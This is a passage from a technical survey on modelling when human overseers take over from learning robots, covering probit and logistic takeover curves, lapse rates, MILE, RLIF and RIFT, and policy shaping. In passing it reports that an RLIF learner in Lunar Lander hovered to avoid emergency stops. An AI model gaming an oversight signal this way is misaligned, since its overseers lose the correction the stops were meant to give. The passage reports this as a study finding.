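As σ shrinks toward zero or β grows without limit, both curves turn into the sharp-threshold rule. As σ grows without limit or β shrinks toward zero, the probability approaches one half at every gap. In *Binary choice*, Bierlaire illustrates both extremes with a traveler for whom the bicycle is better than the metro by 1.2. Under a probit model, the traveler practically always cycles when σ is 0.1, but only 55% of the time when σ is 10.

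The table gives takeover probabilities with c = 1. The gap is negative where the system's action is better than the overseer's own.

| Gap Δ | Sharp rule | Logistic, β = 10 | Logistic, β = 1 | Probit, σ = 1.7 | Logistic, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.401 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.269 | 0.278 | 0.475 |
| 0.56 (plastic) | 0 | 0.012 | 0.392 | 0.398 | 0.489 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
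| 2.8 (glass) | 1 | 1.000 | 0.858 | 0.855 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.599 |

A logistic curve with β = 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.81, but the probit curve that fits it most closely overall has σ = 1.7. The probabilities from these two curves differ by no more than about 0.01 at any gap. The difference is large relative to the probabilities themselves only in the tails, which matters when interpreting a missed takeover.

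The coin-flip limit describes an inattentive person poorly. Somebody asleep in the driver's seat never takes over, but this model has them taking over at half of the steps. Even moderate noise causes frequent unnecessary takeovers when the overseer decides afresh at every step. With β = 1 and c = 1, a robot that does exactly what the overseer would have done still has a 27% chance of a takeover at each step. To bring that down to 1%, βc has to be about 4.6.

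### What the noise can stand for

So far, the noise has come from errors in how the overseer perceives value. For example, the overseer might misjudge the robot's distance from the table edge by a different amount at each glance. A better camera angle would reduce this noise.

The same curve also describes a person who sees the gap perfectly but whose threshold for taking over varies. Bliss (1935), in *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve*, supposes that every organism has its own lethal dose. A given dose kills every organism whose lethal dose is at or below it, so the curve of deaths against dose is the cumulative distribution of individual thresholds. For takeovers, the gap corresponds to the dose, and the threshold varies from moment to moment as the overseer gets tired or remembers the last accident. The noisy version of the supervisor safe-set model has this form because it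 adds a random amount to the margin at each judgement.

Pooling the logs of several people produces a smooth curve even if each person follows a sharp rule, because their thresholds differ. Thurstone thought it safe to assume a normal distribution across a group as long as prejudices did not split the group. The web users whom Guo and colleagues sorted into "hands-on" and "hands-off" groups may be split in this way. If their thresholds form two clusters, the pooled curve would rise in two stages with a flat stretch between them, and neither a probit nor a logistic curve would fit it well.

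Finally, the noise can represent whatever the modeler left out. The overseer may know that one of the tumblers was a wedding present and step in for that one every time. A model without this fact can only treat the extra caution as randomness. O'Reilly's *Unobserved Heterogeneity* explains that the error term in logistic regression can represent all the omitted variables that are independent of the measured ones. More omitted variables mean more noise and a flatter fitted curve. Recording more about the situation reduces this noise without any change in the overseer.

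These causes also differ in how long an error lasts. Misjudgements at successive glances may be independent, but a lenient mood can last all afternoon, and the fact that an item is a wedding present applies for the whole trip. Multiplying the likelihoods of several steps requires the errors to be independent.

### MILE: a Boltzmann action behind a probit gate

An overseer can usually take over in more than one way, and a plain Boltzmann model overstates the chance of takeover when it counts similar corrections as separate options. Suppose there are nine possible corrections, each worth as much, after the effort of stepping in, as letting the robot run. A Boltzmann choice among all ten options gives each a probability of 0.1, so the chance of a takeover is 0.9. With only one possible correction, it would be 0.5. This happens because the model has a property that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*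 (2024) calls independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the odds between two options stay the same no matter what other options are available. Listing the same correction nine times with small variations would therefore make the overseer look much more eager to step in.

MILE, the method of Korkmaz and Bıyık, avoids this by modeling the action and the gate separately. The action that the person would take follows a Boltzmann model with β = 1:

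π_h(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(s, a′))

For each such action, a probit gate gives the probability that the person steps in:

P(takeover | a, s) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

The expectation is over the actions a′ that the person expects from the robot, as given by π̂, the person's mental model of it. The overall chance of a takeover is the average of the gate over the person's possible actions, weighted by π_h. Because the formula averages over these actions, having nine equally good corrections no longer raises the chance of a takeover.

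In the glass tumbler example, the robot has two available actions, the edge path (value 7) and the middle path (value 9.8). The Boltzmann formula gives a probability of 0.94 that the person prefers the middle path. If the person thinks the robot will choose the edge path with probability 0.8, they expect a value of 7.56. With c = 1, the person takes over with probability 0.89 if they prefer the middle path and 0.06 if they prefer the edge path. Weighting these by the Boltzmann probabilities gives a 0.84 chance of takeover. If the person were instead sure that the robot would take the middle path, the chance would be 0.15.

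The effort c represents can be cognitive as well as physical, as Korkmaz and Bıyık explain in a summary published by the University of Southern California.

### Replacing values with log-probabilities

The robot does not know Q, and MILE does not try to learn it directly. Under the Boltzmann formula, the logarithm of an action's probability is its value minus a term that is the same for every action in that state. The term cancels in a comparison:

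ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

In the tumbler example, ln 0.943 − ln 0.057 equals the value gap of 2.8. The learner can therefore compute the gate from an estimate of the person's policy alone. It uses one neural network for that policy, which also becomes the robot's new policy, and another for the mental model, which it discards after training.

The substitution depends on the Boltzmann assumption. A person who always picks the middle path out of habit would appear to value it far more than the edge path, even if the two are nearly as good. The scale is also hard to interpret for continuous actions such as arm movements. If a policy picks movements from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, a movement 0.5 away from the center has a log-probability 50 lower than the central one, even if the difference barely matters for the task.

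### Training on takeovers and silence

For continuous actions, the training loss has two parts:

J = λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂, with λ = 0.5

J₁, the intervention loss, is the binary cross-entropy between the predicted chance of a takeover and what happened at each step, including steps without a takeover. At each step, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model predicted a takeover with probability 0.84, the loss is 0.17 if the person takes over and about 1.8 if they don't. J₂, the policy loss, is the negative log-probability of the person's actions on the steps where they were in control. Training on J₁ adjusts both networks, while training on J₂ adjusts only the policy.

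Training can reduce the penalty for an unexpected silence in two ways. It can make the robot's expected action more probable under the person's policy, which amounts to assuming that the person approves of it. Or it can change the mental model, which amounts to assuming that the person expected something better from the robot. The silence alone does not show which assumption is right. On the real robot, Korkmaz and Bıyık reduced this ambiguity by showing people three of the robot's runs in advance and starting the mental model from the same runs.

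For tasks with a short list of actions, MILE uses a single cross-entropy loss with "no intervention" as an extra option. It calculates the probability of a particular correction by multiplying π_h by the overall chance of a takeover. This is an approximation, because the gate depends on the action the person has in mind. In the tumbler example, the approximation makes the person about 14 times as likely to take over and then follow the edge path as the exact calculation does.

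### Effort and noise set by hand

The scale of the log-probabilities varies by task, so Korkmaz and Bıyık choose c and a noise scale σ by hand for each task. The last column gives Φ(−c/σ), the resulting chance of a takeover when the gap is zero.

| Task | c | σ | Chance of a takeover at zero gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander (simulated) | 3 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Button-Press (simulated) | 150 | 200 | 23% |
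| Drawer-Open (simulated) | 60 | 75 | 21% |
| Peg-Insertion (simulated) | 75 | 175 | 33% |
| Block insertion (real robot) | 70 | 100 | 24% |

The raw values of c and σ mean little by themselves. Bierlaire's *Choice with multiple alternatives* notes that in the logit model, choices determine only the product of the scale parameter and the weights on the options' features. Likewise, multiplying every value, c and σ by ten would leave all the takeover probabilities unchanged. The ratio of c to σ is meaningful, and it varies a great deal between tasks. At steps where the robot is expected to do as well as the person would, the gate almost never opens in Lunar Lander, but it opens at a fifth to a third of them in the other four tasks.

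Rates this high are less surprising given that MILE counts every step on which the person is in control as an intervention, not just the step on which they took over. Someone who has taken over may well keep control for a while after the danger has passed. The gate therefore mixes the decision to take over with the decision to hand back control.

The learner does not estimate c or σ from the overseer's behavior. It uses the same values for a cautious person and a relaxed one, so any difference between the two people has to be represented in the learned policy or the mental model.

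### Simulated overseers that obey the model

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and on three simulated robot-arm tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. In each, a mediocre policy acted and a simulated overseer could take over. An expert policy supplied the overseer's actions, and a network trained on 100 of the robot's runs served as the overseer's mental model. MILE's own gate determined when the overseer stepped in, with c tuned to keep interventions below 30% of steps.

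The comparison methods were HG-DAgger, RLIF, a plain neural network that predicts interventions, and IWR and Sirius, which copy recorded actions but weight the robot's actions differently from the person's. All received the same number of interventions. After one round of training on 15 runs (five for Lunar Lander), MILE had the best result on every task, tying with HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius on Lunar Lander and with RLIF on the peg task.

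Korkmaz and Bıyık then trained in 20 rounds of one run each on the drawer and peg tasks. MILE matched the expert's success rate within 10 rounds and later exceeded it, while most of the other methods fell short. They also gave the other methods up to five full expert demonstrations of the drawer task. RLIF still did worse than MILE. The imitation methods became competitive but leveled off at about the expert's success rate.

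These results show that MILE learns efficiently from few interventions when its model of the overseer is correct. They don't test whether the model is correct, because the simulated overseers follow the same formula that MILE fits. RLIF, by contrast, was at a disadvantage because the overseer did not follow the rule it was designed for and it had far less data than it normally uses.

### The real robot and the ten participants

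The tests with people avoid this circularity. In one, a person supervised a robot arm pushing an octagonal block through a matching hole in a wooden box, with very little clearance. The robot's initial policy, trained on 120 human demonstrations, could not complete the task. The person could take over with a game controller at any time, and the robot retrained after every three runs. Its success rate reached 80% after four rounds, or 12 runs with interventions by Korkmaz and Bıyık's count. HG-DAgger and the other imitation methods struggled to improve the initial policy with the same interface. This test did not include RLIF because it had done less well in simulation.

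Ten people aged 20 to 28 then supervised the robot on the same task. Each first gave five runs for a single round of training, and later two runs in each of five rounds. Nobody told them how often to step in, and they intervened at about 30–40% of steps. MILE predicted their interventions better than a rule that always predicts no intervention, and better than a neural network trained on the person's earlier rounds. Most participants rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

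The rule that always predicts no intervention is a weak baseline. Given those intervention rates, it is right 60–70% of the time but never identifies an intervention. The neural network is a fairer comparison, but it was trained on only a few runs, and with so little data almost any sensible built-in structure should help. The study is therefore decent evidence for a model based on a value gap and a mental model of the robot, but not for the probit curve in particular, because Korkmaz and Bıyık did not test the same structure with a sharp threshold or a logistic gate.

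The MILE paper acknowledges two limitations. The model assumes that people have an accurate mental model of the robot, and its gate uses only the current state, whereas a person may wait to see whether the robot gets into trouble it can recover from. In simulation, the networks also received the three previous states, but the gate still compares values at a single step. Teegavarapu and colleagues object to this reliance on a single step and count MILE's probit gate among the models that their data contradict, although they did not test that gate.

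## What does each model make of missed and spurious takeovers?

Suppose a learner knows every value gap but not the overseer's threshold, c. On six trips, the robot takes actions with gaps of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The overseer lets the first three pass and takes over on the other three. Under a sharp-threshold rule, c must lie between 2 and 3.

On a seventh trip the gap is 5 again, and the overseer does nothing. The takeover at gap 3 requires a threshold below 3, while inaction at gap 5 requires one of at least 5, so no threshold fits both and every sharp rule now has a likelihood of zero. A spurious takeover at gap 0 would also have eliminated every sharp rule, because it requires a negative threshold, which the overseer's inaction at gap 2 rules out. The learner can continue only if it allows for error, and its conclusions about the overseer depend on how it does so.

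### Two readings of one miss

The table gives the likelihood of the log under several models, before and after the miss. All of them have c = 2.5.

| Model | Six clean steps | With the miss at gap 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp rule | 1 | 0 |
| Logistic, β = 4 (steep) | 0.77 | 0.000035 |
| Logistic, β = 1 (shallow) | 0.22 | 0.0168 |
| Logistic, β = 4, with 2% lapses each way | 0.69 | 0.0138 |
| Sharp rule with 2% errors each way | 0.89 | 0.0177 |

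The clean data favor the steep curve over the shallow one by about 3.5 to 1. Adding one missed takeover at gap 5 shifts the odds to about 480 to 1 in favor of the shallow curve. The odds change by a factor of nearly 1,700 because the probability of that miss is 1 in 22,000 under the steep curve and 1 in 13 under the shallow one.

The fourth row adds a lapse rate, which is a constant probability of a wrong response that does not depend on the gap. The formula becomes

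P(takeover) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(Δ − c)

where F is the link function, γ is the chance of a takeover however good the action is, and λ is the chance of a miss however bad it is. With both at 0.02, the steep curve recovers to within a factor of 1.2 of the shallow one. So the same miss fits an overseer with a vague standard, who might let a gap of 5 pass on any given day, and an overseer with a firm standard who happened to be looking elsewhere. The fixed error rates in the last row are the limiting case of the firm standard, since a threshold rule with fixed error rates is the lapse formula with an infinitely steep curve.

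The robot would behave differently under the two readings. If the learner fits both c and β with no lapse rate, the best logistic curve after the miss has a β of about 0.8 and a threshold of about 3.4. Under that curve, the chance of a takeover at a gap of 3 is below 50%, even though the overseer took over the only time the robot tried that gap. Under the steep curve with lapses, the chance is 87%.

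Seven observations cannot settle the choice between the two readings, which depends almost entirely on how often the modeler thinks people miss a takeover. The best lapse-free curve has a likelihood of 0.027. A sharp rule with a miss rate of λ and no spurious takeovers has a likelihood of (1 − λ)³λ, which rises above 0.027 when λ reaches about 3%.

### Lapses in psychophysics

Perception researchers have the same difficulty with people who watch screens for faint signals. They fit a curve, called a psychometric function, to the share of correct or "yes" responses at each signal strength. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, use the four-parameter form above and show how much a single signal missed because of a blink can distort the fitted curve if λ is left out.

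In their example, an observer detects a visual signal in six blocks of 50 trials, choosing between two alternatives each time. In the block with the strongest signal, the observer gets the first 49 trials right, then blinks on the last one and guesses wrong, so the score for that block drops from 100% to 98%. If the fitted curve must rise to 100%, that one trial lowers its slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If λ is free, its fitted value is 0.014 and the slope hardly changes, to 1.062.

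The cause is the logarithm in the log-likelihood. Where a curve predicts near-certain success, a single failure adds the logarithm of a tiny probability to the sum, which is a huge negative number. A curve that must reach 100% can reduce this penalty only by becoming shallower or shifting, which also changes its predictions for the other trials. Wichmann and Hill note that in tasks with yes-or-no responses, predictions close to 0% are just as sensitive. Taking over is a yes-or-no response, so an intervention model needs γ for the same reason it needs λ.

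Wichmann and Hill also measured the bias across many simulated experiments. The observer lapsed on up to 5% of trials, and the experiments varied in length from 120 to 960 trials and in the placement of the six signal strengths. With λ fixed at zero, the fits underestimated the slope by up to 30%. The bias was worst when some of the signals were so strong that the observer should almost always have succeeded. Adding trials left the bias the same size but narrowed the confidence interval around the wrong value, so the true value often lay outside even the 95% interval. Fitting a lapse-free curve to a takeover log could cause the same error, and a longer log would make the wrong estimate look more certain.

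They address this by letting λ vary, but only between 0 and 0.06. They regard a higher lapse rate as a sign that something went wrong with the experiment and that the observer needs encouragement or perhaps replacement. That limit suits a short session in a vision laboratory. Someone who has spent two hours watching a robot that rarely fails may well lapse more often, so there is no obvious reason to apply the same limit there.

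Freeing the lapse rate may also be a less complete remedy than Wichmann and Hill believed. In *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, Prins reports failing to replicate their result that it leaves thresholds and slopes essentially unbiased. Considerable bias remained, especially when an adaptive procedure had chosen the signal strengths. An abstract of the 2012 article, posted by the University of Mississippi, confirms their other finding, that assuming a lapse rate of zero causes serious bias when people do lapse.

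### Data that would separate the readings

Steps with very large gaps best distinguish the two overseers. At gap 10, the chance of a miss is 0.06% under the shallow curve and 2% under the steep curve with lapses. In 100 such steps, the vague overseer would almost certainly miss none and the inattentive one about two. Steps close to the threshold also help, but there the vague overseer misses more. At gap 3, the chance of a takeover is 62% for the vague overseer and 87% for the inattentive one, so the expected numbers of takeovers in 20 steps are about 12 and 17.

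Logs of supervised systems contain few steps of the first kind. A reasonably good robot seldom does anything terrible, and when it starts to, the overseer usually stops it before the gap becomes very large. The documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting psychometric functions, warns that without trials near the ends of the curve, the data contain virtually no information about the lapse rate, and letting the rate vary in the fit does not add any. Prins's solution is a procedure that chooses each new trial to reduce uncertainty about the threshold and slope, and presents very strong signals only when a better estimate of the lapse rate would help do that. An engineer could similarly stage large gaps, preferably in a simulator rather than with a real tumbler.

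The timing of misses can also help distinguish a vague standard from inattention. A vague standard should produce isolated misses, scattered among takeovers at similar gaps, while inattention is more likely to produce runs of misses. *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* analyzed choices by mice and humans with a hidden Markov model, in which behavior depends on an unobserved state that changes from time to time. The strategies lasted tens to hundreds of trials, and subjects often switched several times in a session.

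A lapse rate that treats each step as independent can lead a learner to misread a run of missed takeovers. Suppose the overseer is reading a message during ten consecutive steps with a gap of 5 and misses all ten. Ten independent lapses at 2% each have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷. The shallow curve gives the same run a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹², roughly 600,000 times higher, so the learner infers that the overseer has a vague standard. In a model with an "attending" state and a "not attending" state, one unlikely event would be enough to explain all ten misses.

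Not every lapse comes from inattention, however. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) trained rats to judge whether a series of clicks, flashes or both was faster or slower than 12.5 per second. The rats lapsed on 21% of trials with sound alone and 17% with light alone, but only 6% with both. To test whether the combined signal simply held the rats' attention better, the experimenters made the flashes uninformative on some combined trials by fixing them at 12 per second, close to the boundary. The rats lapsed more on these trials than on the other combined trials, even though both kinds were equally noticeable and the rats could not tell them apart without attending.

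Pisupati and colleagues then changed the rewards. When a correct "fast" response earned 1.5 times as much water, lapses became rarer for the fastest signals and did not change for the slowest. If the rats had been guessing through inattention, the larger reward should have changed lapses at both ends of the curve. The researchers conclude that the rats were exploring, occasionally trying the apparently worse option because they were still unsure what it was worth.

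Rats working for water are very different from people supervising robots. Still, an overseer might allow a bad-looking action out of curiosity about what the robot will do, and might watch a glass tumbler more closely than a plastic one. In either case, the "lapse rate" would depend on the stakes, so a constant λ would be wrong.

Effects carried over from earlier trials can also look like lapses. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* reserves the term "true lapses" for choices that arise outside the weighing of evidence, through inattention, motor error or exploration. An overseer who has just made three takeovers may be quicker to make a fourth, which would look like a random error in a log that doesn't record order.

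### A missed disaster

The logistic and probit curves differ much only in the tails, where misses far past the threshold fall. The table gives the probability of a miss at increasing distances past the threshold.

| Distance past the threshold | Logistic, β = 1 | Probit, σ = 1.7 | Logistic, β = 4, with 2% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0016 | 0.020 |
| 8.5 | 0.0002 | 0.0000003 | 0.020 |

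At 8.5 units from the threshold, the probability of a miss is about 700 times higher under the logistic model than under the probit model. Far from the threshold, the negative logarithm of the miss probability grows in proportion to the distance under a logistic model and roughly with its square under a probit model. With a lapse rate, this logarithm levels off. To match the logistic probability of this miss, the probit model would need a σ of about 2.4 instead of 1.7, which would flatten its predictions for every other step in the log. One missed disaster therefore changes a probit fit much more than a logistic one.

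The difference also matters when the learner trusts its model of the overseer and is unsure about the action. Suppose c = 2.5, the robot has done something either harmless (a gap of 0) or disastrous (a gap of 11), and the overseer did nothing. The overseer's inaction favors "harmless" by about 4,500 to 1 under the logistic model with β = 1, and by about 3.2 million to 1 under the probit model. A robot would have to discard excellent evidence that it had just wrecked something valuable because one person did not react. With 2% lapses each way, the inaction favors "harmless" by only 49 to 1, and no single step can give stronger evidence. If the chance that an overseer is looking at a phone is anywhere near 1%, the odds from both the logistic and probit models are absurdly high.

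Spurious takeovers cannot be as surprising as the worst misses, at least if overseers consider their own actions the best available. The gap is then never negative, so a spurious takeover happens at most c below the threshold. With c = 2.5, the shallow logistic curve and its probit counterpart both give a takeover at gap 0 a probability of 7–8%, so a few of these barely affect the fit. A miss can happen any distance above the threshold, because there is no limit to how bad an action can be.

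### Feedback with a fixed consistency

Some methods drop the curve and keep only the error rate. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) consider a person who watches a learning agent and labels some of its actions "right" or "wrong". They assume the person knows the right answer but noise corrupts the message. Each label agrees with the best policy with probability C, called the consistency. L is the probability that the person gives any feedback at all.

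Let D be the number of "right" labels for an action in a given state minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the learner starts out undecided and the labels are independent, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the action is a good one:

P(good) = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

With C = 0.8, the probability is 0.80 after one "right" label, 0.94 after two and 0.985 after three. One "right" and one "wrong" label cancel out, leaving it at 0.5. With C = 0.55, reaching 0.88 takes ten more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. Dividing through by C^D turns the formula into a logistic curve in D with steepness ln(C/(1 − C)), although its horizontal axis is a count of labels rather than a value gap.

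C is the same for a catastrophe as for a trivial slip, as is the hit rate that Luo and colleagues give their simulated overseer. This limits the harm any single mistake can do, but it also discards the information in how obvious the mistake was. Unlike a takeover model, Griffith and colleagues' method, Advise, infers nothing from silence.

The experimenters tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program in place of the person so that they could set C and L exactly. Advise multiplies its estimate from the labels by the agent's own estimate from the game's rewards, so the labels count for less when they are contradictory. With feedback on half of the actions and C = 0.8, it learned faster than an agent without feedback in both games. One competing method, which converts labels into rewards that bias the agent's choices, did better than Advise in Pac-Man and worse in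 Frogger. On a larger Frogger board, Advise was the only method that still gave a clear benefit, because the others had settings that needed retuning for the new board.

In a later experiment, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, 2015) replaced the program with 26 volunteers, who judged recorded Pac-Man moves. They set C to 0.7 and compared the results with those from a simulated teacher that knew one winning strategy and marked every departure from it as wrong. The scores are averages over 1,000 games of learning.

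| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

The people were better teachers than the program. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people accept several good ways to win, whereas the simulated teacher rejected any that differed from its own. Many of its "wrong" labels were spurious if actions are judged by their value, though correct if they are judged by similarity to the simulated teacher's own choices. A modeler who measures an overseer's error rate against a single expert policy can make the reverse mistake and count sensible tolerance as missed takeovers.

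The volunteers said nothing about 30% of the moves on average, so the meaning of silence matters. The instruction closest to ordinary supervision, in which silence means the robot may carry on, produced the least useful data on both boards. Perhaps people who are allowed to stay silent about merely acceptable moves leave out distinctions that would have helped the learner.

Cederborg and colleagues also point out that the independence assumption can fail, because a teacher who misjudges a particular move once may well misjudge it again. With C = 0.7, five "wrong" labels for the same move count as 69 to 1 against it. If all five come from one misunderstanding, they deserve only the weight of a single label, 2.3 to 1. A longer log does not average out such a misunderstanding as it does random lapses like a glance at a phone.

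### Missed and spurious stops in Lunar Lander

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* tests both missed and spurious takeovers in the game Lunar Lander. The simulated overseer follows a sharp value-gap rule, but each takeover is an emergency stop that ends the run. The learner receives a reward of −1 for each stop, as in the original RLIF.

The experiment compares RLIF, which is trained only to avoid stops, with RIFT, which also receives a small penalty for straying from a prior policy. Here, that policy was learned by imitating an expert's recorded landings and is still noticeably worse than optimal. The experimenters measure success by removing the overseer and counting the landings that score at least 200 points in the game.

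They then added errors at random. The table gives the probability of a spurious stop over a whole successful landing, but the probability of a missed stop for each step that should have triggered one.

| Probability of error | RLIF, spurious stops | RIFT, spurious stops | RLIF, missed stops | RIFT, missed stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 99% | 66% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 58% | 97% | 58% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 47% | 92% | 31% | 99% |
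| 0.9 | 67% | 91% | 45% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 38% | 85% | 53% | 97% |
| 0.98 | 43% | 78% | 34% | 98% |
| 0.99 | 59% | 61% | 20% | 95% |

RIFT still lands 95% of the time when the overseer misses 99 out of 100 bad steps. Spurious stops hurt it more, but the difference is hard to see in the table because the two error rates use different units. If a landing takes 250 steps, a 99% chance of at least one spurious stop corresponds to a chance of only about 1.8% at each step. So wrongly stopping the craft at one or two steps in a hundred does more harm than missing 99% of bad steps.

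If the overseer misses bad steps with a constant probability p, the average reward for such a step changes from −1 to −(1 − p). As with RLIF's fixed error rates, this leaves the best policy unchanged. A craft that keeps taking bad steps also gets stopped eventually. Even if the overseer misses 90% of bad steps, a craft that takes 20 of them has an 88% chance of being stopped at least once.

For RIFT, a smaller penalty for bad steps has the same effect as a larger penalty for leaving the prior policy. Missing 99% of the stops is equivalent to multiplying the weight on the prior by 100. The paper also reports that RIFT performs almost equally well when that weight varies by a factor of 10 to 100, which is consistent with the small loss in the last row.

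Spurious stops also leave the ranking of good and bad steps intact, but each one ends the run, so the learner gets no data on what would have followed. If each landing has a 99% chance of a spurious stop, only about one in ten otherwise successful flights gets halfway, and one in a hundred reaches the ground. The learner then has very little data about touching down, the part of the task that matters most. An overseer who took the controls and later handed them back would cut off less of the run.

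Treating a stop as the true end of the task would make the problem worse. In a separate test, the experimenters treated stops this way but gave no penalty for them, so RIFT should have kept to its prior policy. Instead, it learned to avoid stops above all else, because a run that ends early loses all later reward, and its success rate collapsed. RIFT therefore treats a stop as an interruption in the recording and still counts the estimated value of the next state.

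The results for RLIF are harder to interpret. With no takeover errors, it succeeds only 66% of the time, mainly because hovering avoids stops as well as landing does. Its success rates also vary widely between training runs, with 95% intervals of ±14 to ±25 percentage points, so the rise to 67% at one of the higher levels of spurious stops is not meaningful. At the highest level, RIFT has no measurable advantage over RLIF.

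Both learners average over rewards instead of fitting an intervention model, so no single miss can cause the large swings that a steep logistic or probit likelihood can produce. The experiment supports averaging when errors are random and independent, as the simulated overseers' errors were. No humans took part, and a person who overlooks the same dangerous approach on every flight would give the learner no penalty to average.

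## What does each model make of late takeovers?

Suppose the robot drifts toward the edge of the table and the value gap grows by 0.5 at every step. The overseer's threshold is 2.5, so the first unacceptable step has a gap of 3.0. This overseer always reacts four steps late, so they take the controls when the gap reaches 5.0.

If there is no takeover at 4.5 but there is one at 5.0, a learner that assumes a sharp-threshold rule places the threshold between the two. It also treats the steps at 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5 as acceptable, though none of them is. Further runs won't expose the mistake, because the overseer's constant delay makes them all end at 5.0 too. Random misses, by contrast, would eventually produce contradictory entries in the log.

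Adding a lapse rate doesn't solve the problem. With the true threshold of 2.5, an overseer who misses bad steps at random could produce this log only by missing exactly four in a row on every run. The chance of that is at most about 8% per run, when the miss rate is 80%. A threshold of 4.75 with no misses predicts every run with certainty, so each run favors the wrong threshold by about 12 to 1.

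Missed and spurious takeovers shift the estimated threshold in opposite directions, so their effects partly cancel. A slow reaction can only raise the estimate, which makes the overseer look more tolerant than they are.

### The speed of the drift

The faster the robot goes wrong, the larger the error. If the gap grows by 0.1 a step, the same overseer takes over when the gap reaches 3.0, and the estimate is too high by less than 0.5. If it grows by 0.5 a step, the estimate is too high by at least 2. The overseer therefore seems most tolerant of the dangers that develop fastest.

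Plotting the gap at takeover against the speed of the drift can also reveal the delay. The two cases (3.0 at a speed of 0.1, and 5.0 at a speed of 0.5) lie on a line that starts at 2.5 and rises by 5 for each unit of speed. The starting point is the true threshold, and the slope is the delay in steps plus the one step it takes to get past the threshold. Someone who actually tolerated gaps up to 4.75 would take over at nearly the same gap at either speed. A log in which the drift always has the same speed isn't enough to distinguish the delayed overseer from the more tolerant one.

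### When the delay varies

Now suppose the delay varies from zero to four steps, and the log holds one run for each delay. The takeovers come at gaps of 3.0, 3.5, 4.0, 4.5 and 5.0. No sharp rule fits all five runs, because the takeover at 3.0 requires a threshold below 3.0, while the overseer's failure to take over at 4.5 in the last run requires a threshold of at least 4.5.

A logistic model fits easily, with a best-fit threshold of about 4.2 and a steepness β of about 1.9. Both numbers are wrong, since the true threshold is 2.5 and this overseer applies it without noise. The fitted curve puts the chance of a takeover at only 9% for a gap of 3.0, so the robot would conclude that the overseer usually accepts an action they always object to. More runs with the same mix of delays would only increase the learner's confidence in the 4.2 estimate.

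To correct for the delay, the model has to separate the decision from the movement that follows it. Let q(s) be the probability that the overseer decides to take over at step s, and p(d) the probability that acting on the decision takes d steps. Then

P(takeover at step t) = Σ_d p(d) q(t − d)

With a sharp threshold of 2.5 and five equally likely delays, each of the five runs has a probability of 1/5. This model fits better than the best logistic curve, but the likelihood ratio over the whole log is only 2.5 to 1. Fifty runs in the same proportions would raise the ratio to about 9,000 to 1. A learner that also had to estimate the delays would need more data, or drifts at several speeds.

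### A choice among stopping times

The off-switch model of Jeon and colleagues has two options, stopping the robot now or letting it finish. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, turn this into a choice of when to stop. The person sees the robot's planned path ξ in advance and picks a step t at which it should end:

P(t | ξ) = exp(β r(ξ₀:ₜ)) / Σₖ exp(β r(ξ₀:ₖ))

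Here r(ξ₀:ₜ) is the total reward of the path up to step t, and the sum runs over every possible stopping point from 0 to the end of the plan.

This model gives some probability to stopping the robot after the best moment, but no more than it gives to stopping it too early by the same amount. In the example, suppose the plan lasts 20 steps and each further step is worth 2.5 − Δ to the overseer. The total is then highest if the robot stops after four or five steps. The late overseer lets nine steps pass. With β = 1, the formula gives that a probability of 0.2%, the same as for stopping the robot before it has moved.

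If every run ends after nine steps, the learner can fit the log in two ways. It can lower β to about 0.07, which gives the actual stopping time a probability of 6%, hardly better than the 5% from picking a step at random. Or it can change the reward so that stopping after nine steps becomes the best choice, which repeats the sharp rule's mistake. So the formula allows for lateness as noise but doesn't explain it, because it models an overseer who sees the whole plan in advance and has no reason to react late.

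### Relabelling the steps before a takeover

Most of the practical remedies change the labels and leave the intervention model alone. In expert intervention learning, Spencer and colleagues mark the robot's last 15 steps before a takeover as bad. They chose 15 mainly because their car plans that many steps ahead, about 3 meters, and usually ends up in a bad state after heading toward it for that long. This is much longer than the expert's reaction time, so the window covers both the lag between a bad choice and its visible result and the lag between that result and the takeover. According to them, a badly chosen window gradually degrades the method until it performs much like HG-DAgger.

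Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, use a window of the same length for a different reason. Their system, Sirius, trains a robot arm to copy logged actions, weighting some more heavily than others. Their operator took two seconds on average to react, and the robot takes about 15 actions in that time, so they give the 15 actions before each takeover a weight of zero. The robot neither copies them nor learns to avoid them. When Liu and colleagues treated those actions like any other robot actions, performance fell on both simulated tasks, fitting a nut onto a column and hanging a tool. Each task had only one operator, so the experiment doesn't show how well a window fitted to one person's reactions would suit another's.

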